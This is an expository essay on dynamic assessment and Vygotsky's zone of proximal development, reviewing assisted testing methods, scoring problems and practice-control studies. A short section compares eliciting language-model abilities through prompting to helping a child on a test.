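# Dynamic assessment and the zone of proximal development: what performance with help shows about ability, in learners and in language models

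## What does a test score mean if help would change it?

Dynamic assessment is a family of methods in psychology and education in which an examiner helps a learner during a test and records how the learner responds. A static test, by contrast, is taken without help or feedback. The idea goes back to Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who argued in the early 1930s that children with equal test scores may differ widely in what they can do with help. He called the abilities that show only with help the zone of proximal development, and believed they were still maturing. Psychologists and teachers have since built many procedures on the idea but still disagree about what a success with help shows. People who evaluate language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face a similar question, because a model that fails a task may succeed after someone rewords the request, adds an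 example or trains the model further.

### Two children with the same mental age

Examiners in Vygotsky's day mostly expressed a child's intellectual level as a mental age. They gave the child increasingly difficult problems, each of a kind that children usually solve by a known age, and the hardest level the child solved determined the mental age. A ten-year-old who solved the problems typical of eight-year-olds, but nothing harder, had a mental age of eight. Only work done alone counted, so examiners excluded any answer that followed a leading question or a hint about method.

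Vygotsky (1934) imagines two eight-year-olds who both score at the eight-year-old level on such a test. The examiner then gives them harder problems and helps them. He may show a child how to solve a problem and see whether the child can follow, or begin a solution and let the child finish it. He may also pair the child with a more advanced child, or explain the principle and ask leading questions. With this help, one child solves problems that the norms place at age twelve, while the other solves problems only up to the nine-year-old level.

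Vygotsky told the story more than once, with different details. *The Dynamics of the Schoolchild's Mental Development* (Vygotsky, 2011), a lecture published in English long after his death, presents the pair as children he had studied himself when they entered school. They are ten years old with a mental age of eight, and they again reach twelve and nine with help, but near the end of the lecture a pair of eight-year-olds reach ten and nine. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (Vygotsky, 2017), also translated posthumously, both children start at seven and reach nine and seven and a half. None of these versions lists the problems or records how much help each child needed. The case is therefore poor evidence about how much real children differ. It works better as a thought experiment, which requires only that such a pair could exist.

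In the lecture, Vygotsky asks after the test without help whether the two children are "intellectually equal", and answers that they certainly are. When he asks again after the test with help, he answers no. The children are equal at solving problems alone but unequal at solving them with assistance, so the question "what can this child do?" has no single answer until someone specifies which ability they mean.

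Even "with assistance" is too vague. Vygotsky treats a full demonstration, a half-finished solution and a leading question as interchangeable, but a child might well solve problems for age ten with leading questions and problems for age twelve only after watching a demonstration. A child tested "alone" also gets some help. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann noted in *Dynamic assessment* (2018) that the examiner in an ordinary intelligence test follows a close script but still familiarises the child briefly with the material and tries to establish rapport. Without that help, some children would presumably score lower. A careful statement therefore names the conditions, for example, that this child solves problems for age eight after the standard instructions and problems for age twelve after a demonstration. Elicitation-relative ability is a convenient label for an ability stated together with the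 help under which someone showed it.

A defender of the static test could accept all this and still give the most weight to what a child can do alone, since that is what adults mostly want to know, and an examiner who helps mixes his own ability into the child's score. Vygotsky thought that this attitude rested on a mistake about imitation. Testers threw out assisted answers, he wrote, because they believed that anyone can imitate anything, so a copied solution reveals nothing about the mind of the person copying. He pointed out that if he is stuck on an arithmetic problem and someone begins to solve it, he can finish it at once, but if the problem is in higher mathematics, which he does not know, watching will not help him. He also cited Wolfgang Köhler's experiments, in which chimpanzees could imitate only actions about as difficult as those they could manage independently.

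The blackboard example shows that how far help takes a person depends on the person, so assisted performance carries some information about them. But some assisted successes may not be informative, because a child can write down a number that the examiner has just read out. Vygotsky excludes this kind of mechanical copying by definition, counting only imitation that rests on understanding. The definition is reasonable, but the examiner still has to find out whether the child understood or copied.

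### What testers want from a score

A test's construct is the ability or trait it is meant to measure. The same set of arithmetic problems might be used to measure skill at arithmetic, general reasoning, or readiness for next year's course. Choosing the construct becomes harder when the test includes help. Researchers have described dynamic assessment as measuring learning ability, learning potential or cognitive modifiability, often as though these were the same thing. Elliott and colleagues object that if the terms differ in meaning, researchers would need different evidence for each.

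EBSCO, a publisher of research databases, defines a reliable test as one that produces similar results when similar groups take it under similar circumstances over time. A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a vocabulary test in very small print might rank a class in the same order every week, but that order might depend more on the children's eyesight than on the words they know.

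American testing standards define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use (reproduced in a National Institute of Statistical Sciences presentation on the standards' revision; NISS, 2015). Validity therefore applies to each interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. The same mathematics score might be good evidence that a pupil has learned last year's syllabus but poor evidence that the pupil will cope with a harder course, so each interpretation needs its own support.

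If the two children would both score eight again next week, their scores are reliable. For a teacher who wants to set homework that each child can finish without a parent, eight may be exactly the right number for both. But if the teacher wants to know which child would keep up in a more demanding class, the static score gives the same forecast for both, while the assisted scores give different ones. The example contains no evidence about which forecast would come true.

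Defenders of static tests object that help makes scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, as eyesight does in the vocabulary test. Psychologists call this construct-irrelevant variance. If an examiner prompts one child more generously than another, some of the difference in their scores comes from the examiner. Elliott and colleagues report that conventional testers typically regard assistance as a source of error. Proponents of dynamic assessment object that a test without help leaves out part of the construct, as a measure of anxiety would if it recorded only heart rate. Poehner (2011) writes in *Dynamic Assessment* that all the varied approaches to dynamic assessment share the premise that independent performance reveals only part of what a learner is capable of. Neither objection can be settled until someone decides what the test is meant to measure. Prompting interferes with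 measuring independent problem solving, but it is necessary for measuring how well a child takes up instruction.

All of this depends on the distinction between competence, what a person is able to do, and performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. An examiner sees only performance and has to infer competence from it. Success on an unaided test is fairly good evidence of competence, because people rarely solve problems beyond their ability except by a lucky guess. Failure is weaker evidence that competence is lacking. Elliott and colleagues point out that reading a low score as low ability assumes that the child fully understood what the examiner wanted and was in a position to do their best. They mention children who shrink back after an initial failure, or from unfamiliar content or a daunting encounter with a strange adult, and such children may fail at tasks they are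 able to do.

Help can rule out some of these explanations for failure. An examiner who rephrases the question or encourages the child will learn whether confusion or nerves was the problem. But success then becomes harder to interpret, because the examiner contributed to it.

### Supplying, revealing and building

In an invented example, a nine-year-old has to work out how many packs of pencils a teacher must buy to get 45, when the shop sells them only in packs of six. At first the child writes nothing. After some help, the child writes "eight", which is correct. The child's score is zero before the help and one after it, so the gain score is one point.

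The help may have supplied the answer. Perhaps the examiner said that seven packs are too few and nine too many, and the child wrote down the number in between. Any child who can count could have done that, so the success isn't evidence that the child can solve such problems.

The help may have revealed an ability that was already there. Perhaps the child didn't know what a "pack" was, and the examiner explained that it is a bundle the shop will not split. The child then divided 45 by six, saw that seven packs would be three pencils short, and rounded up. The examiner taught no arithmetic, but removed an obstacle to using arithmetic the child could already do.

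The help may instead have built an ability. Perhaps the child had no method for such problems, and the examiner spent fifteen minutes teaching the child to count up in sixes, keep track of the packs, and stop at the first total that is large enough. The child reached 48 at the eighth pack and can now solve problems that were too hard at the start of the session.

How to interpret the original zero depends on what the help did. If the examiner supplied the answer, the zero is still correct and the one should be ignored. If the help revealed an ability the child already had, the zero was too low from the start. If the help built a new ability, the zero was correct when the examiner recorded it but is now out of date. The gain score is the same in all three cases, so the examiner needs further evidence to distinguish them, such as whether the child can solve a new problem without help.

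In real sessions, the effects of help are harder to separate than in the pencil problem. The hint "try counting in sixes" can remind one child of a familiar method and teach it to another. A single demonstration may remind a child of one step and teach the next. Some procedures are also designed to move from one effect to another. Poehner describes assessments in which the examiner works through a fixed list of prompts, one at a time, until the learner answers correctly or the list runs out. The last prompt is usually the solution with an explanation. A child who answers correctly after that prompt has received the answer from the examiner, but may also have learned something from the explanation.

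Researchers also disagree about whether building an ability during an assessment spoils the result. It does if the goal is to find out what the child could do before the test, because the assessment has changed the ability it was meant to measure. Poehner, following Vygotsky, takes nearly the opposite view, that an examiner has to try to develop a learner's abilities to understand them, and learns less by only observing. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, provided that the result is reported with a description of the help. But an examiner who has taught a child a method cannot defensibly claim that the child already knew it.

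### A language model that passes after an example

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes which piece of text is likely to come next, adds a piece, and repeats. The computation depends on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers over and over so that the model predicts its training text better. When people use the model without training it further, its weights don't change.

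The prompt is the text a user gives the model. It may contain only a question, or it may also include instructions, background information and worked examples. When the examples or information in the prompt improve the model's performance, researchers call this in-context learning, which does not change the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on chosen examples. Elicitation is any effort to get a model to show what it can do, whether by prompting, tools or training.

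These efforts make a large difference to what models achieve. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), attributes a growing share of the improvement in general-purpose systems to techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as refining a model for specific tasks. It also calls the performance of leading systems "jagged" because they have reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still fail at some tasks that look simple. An evaluator who sees a model fail at something simple therefore cannot attribute the failure to general weakness, and has reason to ask in another way.

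In an invented example, an evaluator asks a model to put four words, cherry, fig, mango and plum, in order "by their endings". The model returns them in alphabetical order. The evaluator wanted them ordered by last letter (fig, plum, mango, cherry) and marks the answer wrong. The evaluator then repeats the request, preceded by a worked example in which lemon, peach and apple become apple, peach, lemon. This time the model returns the four words in the right order.

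This looks like the case of the child with the pencils, who failed and then succeeded with some help. The same three descriptions could apply. The model may have been able to sort by last letter from the start but misunderstood "endings" until the example clarified it. It may have had no usable procedure until the example provided a pattern to follow. Or, if the evaluator had used the four test words in the worked example, the model could have copied their order. One success does not show whether "revealing" and "building" mean the same for a program with frozen weights as for a nine-year-old. The evaluator can safely record only an elicitation-relative result: on these four words, the model failed when asked plainly and succeeded after one worked example.

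## Is the zone of proximal development a measurement or a way of teaching?

Vygotsky defined the zone of proximal development as the distance between the level at which a child solves problems alone and the level the child reaches with an adult's guidance or with more able peers. This definition suggests a measurement, in which an examiner finds both levels and subtracts one from the other. But Vygotsky introduced the idea while discussing schooling, and many teachers have taken it as a description of how good teaching works. An examiner can measure the zone only if it exists before the help begins, whereas on the teaching reading the help may create it.

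### Help as a probe

In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), Vygotsky wrote that a gardener cannot judge an orchard by its ripe fruit alone. He applied the comparison to mental capacities, which he called functions, such as deliberate attention and logical memory. The problems a child solves alone show which functions have matured, and those the child solves only with help show which are still maturing. He measured the zone in years, so the two children with a mental age of eight, who reached twelve and nine with help, have zones of four years and one year.

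Comparing children by what they can do with help works only if help has limits. Vygotsky insisted that a child can always do more with help, but not "infinitely more". He repeated his contrast between arithmetic and higher mathematics, this time using a differential equation as the example, and added that if he could not play chess, he could not play a match even if a master showed him how. If people could imitate anything, both children would have solved every problem, and their assisted levels would not have differed.

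A novice could win a chess match by moving each piece wherever a master told him to, but Vygotsky's definition of imitation requires understanding, so it excludes this as mere copying. *The ZPD, Second Language Learning, and the Transposition ~ Transformation Dialectic* (Poehner and Lantolf, 2021) illustrates the distinction with an orchestra. Someone without musical training might copy a conductor's gestures exactly but could not direct the players in another piece, whereas an apprentice who understands what each gesture means to the musicians could.

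Vygotsky also offered a way to tell understanding from training, taken from research on animals. When an animal or a person grasps how a solution works, he wrote, errors fall at once from one hundred per cent to zero and stay there. When success comes from training, errors fall slowly over many repetitions. This criterion is too simple. A child who has just heard the answer to a problem will also stop getting that problem wrong, and a child who understands long division may keep making slips for weeks. A sudden drop in errors is better evidence of understanding if the problems keep changing, so that the child cannot repeat a remembered answer.

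### Teaching that runs ahead of development

Jean Piaget, a Swiss psychologist whose work Vygotsky admired and criticised, tried to keep the effects of teaching out of his evidence. In an essay on teaching and mental development, Vygotsky describes Piaget asking a five-year-old why the sun does not fall down. A child that age has no ready answer, so the reply should show how the child thinks rather than what adults have taught. Vygotsky objected that this method assumes thinking develops independently of teaching.

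In *Thinking and Speech*, Vygotsky argued that useful teaching runs ahead of development and leads it. His main example is writing. A child who speaks well still finds writing hard, because it has no sound and no listener, and the child feels little need for it. Writing also requires the child to do deliberately what speech does automatically, such as separating a word into its sounds. Schools teach writing before these capacities have matured, and Vygotsky argued that the teaching itself makes them develop.

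Vygotsky made a similar argument about grammar, which critics of the time wanted to drop from schools because children already decline nouns and conjugate verbs before they arrive. A young Russian child easily pronounces the sounds "sk" in the word for Moscow, but cannot produce them when asked for those sounds alone. In his account, the child has the ability but does not know it, and so cannot use it at will. Lessons partly reveal this existing ability and partly build a new one, which is deliberate control over the sounds.

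Vygotsky accepted the usual lower threshold, below which a child is not ready for a subject, and added an upper one, above which lessons no longer change anything because the relevant functions have finished developing. Between these thresholds, a child's thinking need not develop in step with the lessons. The first four steps of an arithmetic course might do little for a child's arithmetical thinking, and the fifth might help the child make sense of the others. If so, an examiner who helps the child after the fourth step could reach a very different conclusion from one who helps after the fifth.

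Vygotsky's wording supports both readings. He writes that the functions needed for writing have not begun to develop when lessons start, but in the next sentence he says they have just entered their first phases. The first statement implies that teaching creates these functions, while the second implies that it develops something already present that a sufficiently careful examiner might have detected.

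Translation has added to the difficulty. The Russian word *obuchenie* covers both teaching and learning, and Johnsen (2020), in *Vygotsky's Legacy Regarding Teaching-Learning Interaction and Development*, notes that English translators have variously used "learning", "instruction" and "teaching". The best-known translation, from 1978, uses "learning", which makes the zone look more like a fact about the individual pupil. Poehner and Lantolf also compare two translations of the definition itself. In the 1978 version, the child's higher level is "determined through" problem solving with others, and in the 2011 version it is "defined with the help of" such tasks. They take the first wording to mean that the joint work makes the level possible, whereas in the second the work only helps to identify it. But "determined" can mean either "caused" or "found out" in English, so the wording cannot settle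 the question.

### Scaffolding

Teachers now often explain the zone through scaffolding, an idea with a separate origin. In *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) studied how a tutor helped young children build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The tutor handled the parts of the task that were beyond the child, so that the child could concentrate on the rest. This might mean getting the child interested, reducing the number of choices, keeping the child on the goal, pointing out an important feature, easing frustration or demonstrating a step. The researchers also held that a child must be able to recognise a solution before producing it. This is close to Vygotsky's point about imitation, since in both accounts help is useless to someone who cannot see what it is for.

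Kohn (2019), an education writer, points out that the 1976 article does not mention Vygotsky. Bruner connected the two ideas in the following decade. *The early history of the scaffolding metaphor* traces the word "scaffolding" to Vygotsky's notebooks, among other places, although Kohn writes that, as far as he can tell, Vygotsky never used it. Vygotsky and his colleague Alexander Luria also used the image in 1930 for a child learning to walk. Smagorinsky (2018), who shared that passage on a mailing list, thinks the resemblance is superficial because the child uses whatever supports are at hand and no adult designs them.

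The difference matters because scaffolding can get a task finished without teaching the learner anything. A tutor who hands over each block in the right order will get a finished pyramid from almost any child. Poehner and Lantolf complain that accounts of scaffolding are often vague about how completing a task relates to developing the abilities behind it, and how a tutor should decide when to help and when to hold back. They prefer Vygotsky's comparison to a gardener, who looks at what is budding before deciding what to do. They also worry that treating the zone as a hidden potential makes abilities look "already present in individuals", when Vygotsky thought culture and teaching create them.

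Moll (1990), in *Vygotsky's zone of proximal development*, moves further from measurement. He argues that seeing the zone as the transfer of a skill from adult to child is too narrow, and that adults should use exploratory talk and other social support, rather than structured cues, to help children take control of their own learning. Moll also looks for zones that belong to a whole class, and accepts a child's ability to take part in new kinds of joint activity as evidence of progress, even without a solo performance afterwards. This is a reasonable aim for a classroom, since much adult work is collaborative too. However, it gives an examiner less evidence of what each child can do, because a child may take part in a successful discussion while others do most of the thinking.

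### Chaiklin's objections

Seth Chaiklin argued in *The Zone of Proximal Development in Vygotsky's Analysis of Learning and Instruction* (2003) that most uses of the concept, in testing and in teaching, rest on assumptions Vygotsky did not make. According to Johnsen, Chaiklin found the concept in only eight of Vygotsky's many texts and thought it made sense only within a larger theory of how children develop.

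Chaiklin calls the belief that a person has a zone for every skill the generality assumption. He asks why Vygotsky, if he meant that, did not call it the zone of proximal learning. The textual evidence supports Chaiklin, since Vygotsky contrasted teaching that promotes a child's general development with training in typing or riding a bicycle, and tied the zone to that kind of teaching.

The assistance assumption is that the most important feature of the zone is the presence of a more competent helper. Chaiklin considers the helper's competence secondary. People have always known that children do better with help, and he is more interested in what a particular child's response to it reveals about development. The potential assumption is that the zone is a property of the learner that makes learning easy once a teacher has found it. Vygotsky expected learning to be hard, and wrote that school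 subjects demand more than a child can do and force the child to rise above himself.

In place of these assumptions, Chaiklin distinguishes an objective zone from a subjective one. The objective zone belongs to a period of childhood in a given society, and consists of the functions that children of that age have to form to enter the next period, such as the deliberate control of thought needed for school. A child's subjective zone is how far that child has come in forming them. On this account, before an examiner can find a child's zone by giving help on a puzzle, someone has to show that the puzzle draws on a function that matters for the next period, and that success with help indicates that the function is developing.

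Chaiklin is probably right about what Vygotsky meant, but a later idea can be useful even if it departs from its source. Barbara Rogoff, a psychologist who studies how children learn in different cultures, thinks Vygotsky focused too much on school-like instruction and overlooked other ways children learn alongside adults. A researcher who measures how quickly adults learn Spanish grammar with hints may also find something useful. Chaiklin's argument shows only that the researcher cannot use Vygotsky's claims about maturing functions to explain the result.

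### What the 1935 study found

Vygotsky's main evidence that the zone has predictive value comes from a lecture published in Russian in 1935. He started from a puzzle about IQ, the ratio of a child's mental age to actual age. According to the studies he cited, children who entered school with high IQs tended to lose points in later years, and those with low IQs tended to gain them. Yet the children who started with high IQs did best in their schoolwork. Initial IQ therefore seemed to predict achievement but not improvement.

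To find a better predictor of improvement, Vygotsky grouped children by both IQ and the size of their zones, counting a zone of more than three years as large and one of less than two as small. This gave four types, such as children with a high IQ and a small zone, which he could compare to see whether IQ or zone size mattered more. He reported that children with similar zones developed more alike than children with similar IQs, both in how their IQs changed and in "relative achievement", meaning progress from their own starting points.

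The lecture is a summary and leaves out most of what a reader would need to check this claim. Vygotsky says that the study was "on a massive scale" and that one could have taken 40, 400 or 4,000 children, but he does not say how many he took. For this comparison he gives no scores, no list of problems and no measure of how similar the groups were, so readers cannot work out how much better the zone predicted progress or whether the difference was larger than chance would produce. The design also leaves out children with zones between two and three years, and comparing only the extremes usually makes a predictor look stronger than it would across a whole class.

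The result also depends on which outcome is measured. Vygotsky illustrates relative achievement with one child who goes from 20 words a minute to 30 and another who goes from five to 15. Both gain ten words, but he counts the first as improving one and a half times and the second threefold. In his own table, the children's order in absolute achievement still follows their IQ. At most, then, the study shows that zone size predicted improvement better than IQ did, although he goes on to claim the same for "school achievement" in general.

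Regression to the mean may be a simpler explanation for part of the original puzzle. Some children score unusually high or low on a first test through luck, and they tend to score nearer the average when they take it again. High scores would therefore fall and low scores rise even if school had no effect. Vygotsky preferred to explain the fall by the children's homes. He suggested that children from families with books had "run through" much of their zones before school, which gave them high IQs but little left to develop. He put the proportion of such children at about 57 per cent, from his data on two schools.

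That explanation treats the zone as a quantity that teaching can use up, which fits the view that the zone is a measurement. But in the same lecture he reports a second comparison, in which a child's match with the class mattered even more than zone size had in the first. Literate children among illiterate classmates, and illiterate children among literate classmates, made less progress than children who resembled their classmates. If that is correct, even a perfect measurement of a child's zone would leave out much of what determines progress.

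Using the size of the zone to forecast development is also a problem. Poehner and Lantolf discuss an example from the historians of psychology René van der Veer and Jaan Valsiner, in which a four-year-old has a mental age of four and a half but solves problems for age seven with help. The zone is two and a half years, so the child should supposedly reach a mental age of seven without help in two and a half years. Van der Veer and Valsiner object that this assumes nothing else in the child's life will change. The forecast also implies that all children develop at the same pace, whatever the size of their zones. If a zone of four years takes four years to close and a zone of one year takes one, every child advances by one year of mental age per year. For children with larger zones to develop faster, their zones must close faster than that, and Vygotsky does not say how much faster.

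### Can the zone exist before the help?

Van der Veer and Valsiner think that nobody can observe a maturing function directly. An examiner who sees a child succeed with help infers that the ability is developing, but can check this only later, by seeing whether the child succeeds alone. By then the child has had more teaching, possibly including some from the examiner. A later success could therefore mean either that the function was already half-formed when the child was examined or that the teaching formed it.

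Poehner and Lantolf suggest tracking how explicit the help has to be over time. If a learner who needed a full explanation in March needs only a vague hint in May, the examiner can see that the ability is developing before the learner is fully independent. They draw on sessions in which the linguist Ali Aljaafreh helped students of English revise their essays. Some students who had found no errors when working alone spotted one after he sat down beside them, before he had offered any help with the text. His presence alone is unlikely to have taught them grammar, so it is more natural to treat their success as a measurement of ability they already had. When a student succeeds only after a full explanation, teaching accounts for the success at least as well.

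The two readings are partly compatible. Sugar is soluble in water, though not in oil, even before anyone dissolves it. A child might likewise have a definite readiness to respond to a certain kind of help before receiving any. Vygotsky's comparison of children working with the same educator requires only this. The readings conflict when the help changes the child, because a second examiner would then find a different readiness from the one the first set out to measure. They also conflict if the zone depends so heavily on the helper that two competent examiners would rank the same children differently. Whether it does is an empirical question, and Vygotsky reports no study in which he varied the examiner.

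He could not easily have run one with the procedure he described. He set no order for offering the different kinds of help, no rule for when to stop, and no way to score a success lower when it took more help. Researchers who later wanted to compare children's scores had to devise their own hints and scoring rules.

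## How is a dynamic assessment carried out and scored?

In the 1960s, the American psychologist Milton Budoff began the earliest research on dynamic assessment outside the Soviet Union. He suspected that intelligence tests underrated many children from poor families, who had had little chance to learn what the tests demand. So he taught the children how to solve such problems and then tested them again. Later researchers either kept this order or moved the help into the test itself, so that a learner gets a hint right after a wrong answer. Researchers call the format "sandwich" when the teaching comes between two tests and "cake" when help comes in layers throughout one test (Orikasa, 2022, *A Review of Dynamic Assessment*).

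### Test, teach, retest

Budoff used established tests, such as one where a child arranges coloured blocks to match a printed design. The child first takes the test alone, under the usual rules. A trainer then teaches strategies for solving that kind of problem, and the child takes the test again, still alone. The tester compares the two scores.

Budoff gave everyone the same training, unlike the Israeli psychologist Reuven Feuerstein, whose examiners adapt their help to each child. Resing (2013), in *Dynamic Testing and Individualized Instruction*, describes Budoff training pupils in fairly large groups, with short instructions on paper. This makes it practical to test many children and prevents a generous examiner from raising anyone's score. Resing objects that the second score shows that a pupil has learned something but not how. A pupil who misunderstood the first instruction and one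 who followed everything but the last step could finish with the same score.

Budoff sorted children into three groups. High scorers did well on the first test, gainers improved after the training, and nongainers did poorly both times. Poehner (2008), in *Prevailing Models of Dynamic Assessment*, notes that Budoff reported the results to schools without proposing any follow-up teaching, and that he did not investigate whether another kind of training would have changed the gains. Being classed as a nongainer therefore shows only that a child did not gain from that particular training, not that the child cannot learn.

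Poehner also distinguishes this from coaching for an entrance exam, which raises scores too. He says a coach raises the score to help a student reach some other goal, such as a university place, while Budoff treated the rise as a sign of how well the child would learn in future. This difference in purpose does not change what caused the rise. A child may learn a trick that works only on block designs from either kind of teacher.

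### Hints within each item

In the 1980s the American psychologists Joseph Campione and Ann Brown developed graduated prompts, a procedure with a fixed list of hints for each problem, starting with the vaguest and ending with the full answer. The idea of giving children only as much help as they need to reach a solution is older. Resing finds it in the work of Otto Selz, who described training children this way in 1935.

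Suppose an examiner asks a learner to continue the series N G O H P I Q J with four more letters. The answer is R K S L, because the series alternates between two stretches of the alphabet, one starting at N and the other at G. The learner first tries alone. After each wrong answer, the examiner reads the next hint and lets the learner try again:

1. "Look for a pattern in the letters."
2. "Letters that belong together may not be next to each other."
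3. "Start at N and read every second letter."
4. "Two runs of the alphabet take turns. One is N, O, P, Q and the other is G, H, I, J. Continue both."
5. "The answer is R, K, S, L. R follows Q in the first run and K follows J in the second. Then each run moves on by one more letter."

Mira and Tom, two invented learners, both begin by writing K L M N, which continues the alphabet from the final J. A static test would give each of them zero. After the first hint, Mira writes R K S L, so her score is one hint. Tom makes no progress with the first two hints. After the third he writes R S T U, which continues one run but omits the other. After the fourth he writes R K S L, so his score is four hints.

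The order of the hints matters because if the examiner had started with the fourth, both learners would probably have succeeded at once and looked equal again. But the counts need careful reading. The fourth hint contains the whole rule, so Tom only had to recite two parts of the alphabet and alternate between them. His answer R S T U was half right, though, and a plain hint count gives him no credit for that. Mira's hint contained almost no information, and she might have solved the series if the examiner had simply told her to try again.

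Campione and Brown had learners work through a series of similar problems until they could solve them independently. The main score was the number of hints a learner needed to reach that point. The examiner then gave transfer tasks, which combined the same rules in new ways or added a related rule, and kept offering hints if the learner got stuck. The resulting profile recorded how quickly the learner picked up the rules and how far the learner could extend them. Poehner thinks this interest in speed departs from Vygotsky, who cared less about how fast a child reaches an endpoint chosen by the tester than about promoting the child's further development.

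The full procedure takes time. Veerbeek and Vogelaar (2025), in *Dynamic Testing of Instructional Needs*, explored a shorter version that keeps only the training with graduated prompts. This version can show how much help a child needs, but it cannot yield a gain score because there is no test before and after the training.

### Recording mistakes and reasons

Jürgen Guthke and his colleagues in Leipzig built a family of procedures called learning tests. Early versions offered very little help. The examiner asked a learner who had made a mistake to think again, and revealed the solution if the second attempt failed. Later versions have five standard hints. Poehner's example is a language aptitude test in which the learner sees shapes paired with words from an invented language and must work out a missing phrase. After one mistake the examiner says only, "Please, think about it once again."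 In the next three hints, the examiner directs the learner to the most useful rows of examples, then names those rows, then points out what to compare in them. Finally, the examiner gives the answer, "gadu ski la", and explains that "gadu" means the triangle, "ski" means the square, and "la" describes how the shapes are placed.

Guthke's first hint addresses the doubt about Mira, since a learner who succeeds after it needed only a second chance. His score combines the number of hints with the time the learner took. He also reported a profile showing which mistakes the learner made, such as forgetting which word went with which shape, and which kinds of help worked. Teachers could use the profile to plan lessons. The learner then took a parallel test, again with hints, and Guthke counted needing fewer or less explicit hints as development. By this standard Tom would have made progress if he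 needed only two hints on a similar series next month, although a static test would still give him zero.

In their testing-the-limits approach, Jerry Carlson and Karl Heinz Wiedl changed the conditions under which people took a test, for example by adding hints, asking learners to think aloud, or doing both in different orders. They then compared the results with those of the ordinary test. Guthke sometimes asked learners to explain a correct answer, mainly to catch lucky guesses. Carlson and Wiedl wanted explanations of wrong answers too, because they cared more about how a learner had reached an answer than about whether it was right.

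Some of their requests were mainly meant to let the examiner follow the learner's thoughts. Others could change those thoughts, such as a request to explain why the chosen answer is right and each alternative is wrong. A learner who has to reject every alternative may notice one that deserves a second look. Poehner reports a consistent finding that people with low scores on ordinary tests improve more when they have to talk through the problems than people with high scores do. He suggests that the high scorers have already mastered the thinking that talking supports. High scorers also have less room to improve, which could explain part of the difference.

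In the letter example, asking for reasons would show the examiner how each learner solved the series. Suppose Mira says she split the series into pairs, NG, OH, PI and QJ, and moved both letters forward each time. Tom, who has just heard the fourth hint, describes two separate runs of letters. Both explanations fit the series, so the examiner could not have learned from the answers or the hint counts that the two learners were using different methods.

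### One performance, several scores

Suppose now that the hints on the N G O H series were part of a longer session. Before it, Mira and Tom each took a test of ten letter series alone. Afterwards they took a parallel test, also alone. Two weeks later they took a third test without help, in which one of the two runs in each series went backwards. These are the invented results:

| Measure | Mira | Tom | Who does better |
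|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone, out of 10 | 5 | 2 | Mira |
| Hints needed on N G O H P I Q J | 1 | 4 | Mira |
| Score after help, out of 10 | 7 | 6 | Mira |
| Gain score | 2 | 4 | Tom |
| Later test alone, out of 10 | 3 | 6 | Tom |

The methods the two learners described could explain the later result. One series on the third test might be C Z D Y E X F W, which continues G V H U. Tom can continue one run forwards and the other backwards. If Mira moves both letters of the last pair forward, as she did before, she writes G X H Y, which is wrong. Mira needed less help than Tom with the original series, but the method she found for herself works on fewer problems.

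A teacher can use the number of hints to judge how much support each learner needs with a new kind of problem. But the hints are not equal units of help. The step from the third hint to the fourth gives away far more than the step from the first to the second, so Tom did not need exactly four times as much help as Mira. The count also depends on the examiner, or the computer, recognising a right answer. In *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample*, Hendriks, Vogelaar and colleagues (2025) tried a computerised test with adult psychiatric patients. The program could not reliably tell some shapes apart and gave six patients too many hints, so the researchers had to leave the scores from the training phase out of their analysis.

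The score after help is the simplest measure of what a learner can do now. It still reflects where the learner started, as Mira leads on the second test too, though by less than on the first. The gain score subtracts the starting level, but it favours learners with more room to improve. Tom could have gained up to eight points and Mira only five. Subtraction also makes the score less reliable, because chance affects both tests. Orikasa describes a score based on the gain, which the psychologists Alex Kozulin and Erica Garb used to separate students of English with high learning potential from those with low potential. Orikasa points out that such a score may depend on the quality of the teaching between the tests.

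Performance on later items without hints is the most direct evidence of whether the help had a lasting effect. It also takes the longest to collect, and a learner may have had other lessons in the meantime. Reporting a single number for "learning potential" hides the choice between these measures, which in this example determines which learner ranks first.

### Practice without help

Tom's four-point gain may have come entirely from practice rather than from the hints. He had worked on the same kind of puzzle several times, and people often improve at puzzles just by doing them. Researchers can estimate this effect with a practice-only control group, which works on the same problems as the trained group but receives no help.

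In *Progression paths in children's problem solving*, Resing, Bakker and colleagues (2017) studied 104 Dutch children aged seven and eight. They used a reasoning test to make the groups similar, then randomly assigned 52 children to training and 52 to practice. In each puzzle, a child saw animals in three boxes and had to fill a fourth with animal cards so that the last two boxes were related in the same way as the first two. The animals could change from box to box in type, colour, size, number, direction or position.

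All the children attempted 20 puzzles in each of four weekly sessions. Between the second and third, the trained children worked through seven more puzzles with graduated prompts. The examiner began with general advice and pointed out which boxes belonged together. For a child who kept failing, the examiner went on to explain all the changes, and finally built the answer together with the child, one feature at a time. The practice group attempted the same puzzles without hints or feedback. The average numbers of correct answers were:

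| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 4.10 | 5.60 | 5.94 | 6.31 |
| Training | 4.44 | 6.25 | 9.38 | 8.96 |

Both groups improved between the first two sessions, before anyone had received a hint. Between the second and third, the trained children gained 3.13 points and the practice group only 0.34, which is good evidence that the training helped. From the first session to the third, the trained children gained 4.94 points and the practice group 1.84, so practice probably accounts for more than a third of the trained children's improvement. A researcher who had tested only the trained children, in the first and third sessions, might have credited the whole gain to the training.

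Resing and colleagues also asked the children how they had solved each puzzle, and counted how many of the 110 changes between boxes each child could explain. Children who only practiced averaged between 20 and 24 in every session, while the trained children's average rose from about 27 before the training to about 37 after it. The researchers think the help deepened the children's understanding. It may have, but the trained children had also heard the examiner give correct explanations, and some may have learned what sort of answer the examiner wanted.

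The training differed from practice in more than the hints. Trained children also learned whether their answers were right, and their extra session lasted 30 to 60 minutes, while practice sessions lasted 20 to 40. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole training session, not just the hints. To separate the effect of the hints from that of the feedback, researchers would need another group that heard only "right" or "wrong" after each answer.

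In *Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items*, Vogelaar, Sweijen and Resing (2019) gave 74 children a similar test, but their control group spent the training sessions on mazes and dot-to-dot pictures. The trained children improved more. They had also seen more analogies, so the researchers could not rule out practice as part of the reason. They recommend that future studies include both kinds of control group, along with a second kind of training to compare with graduated prompts.

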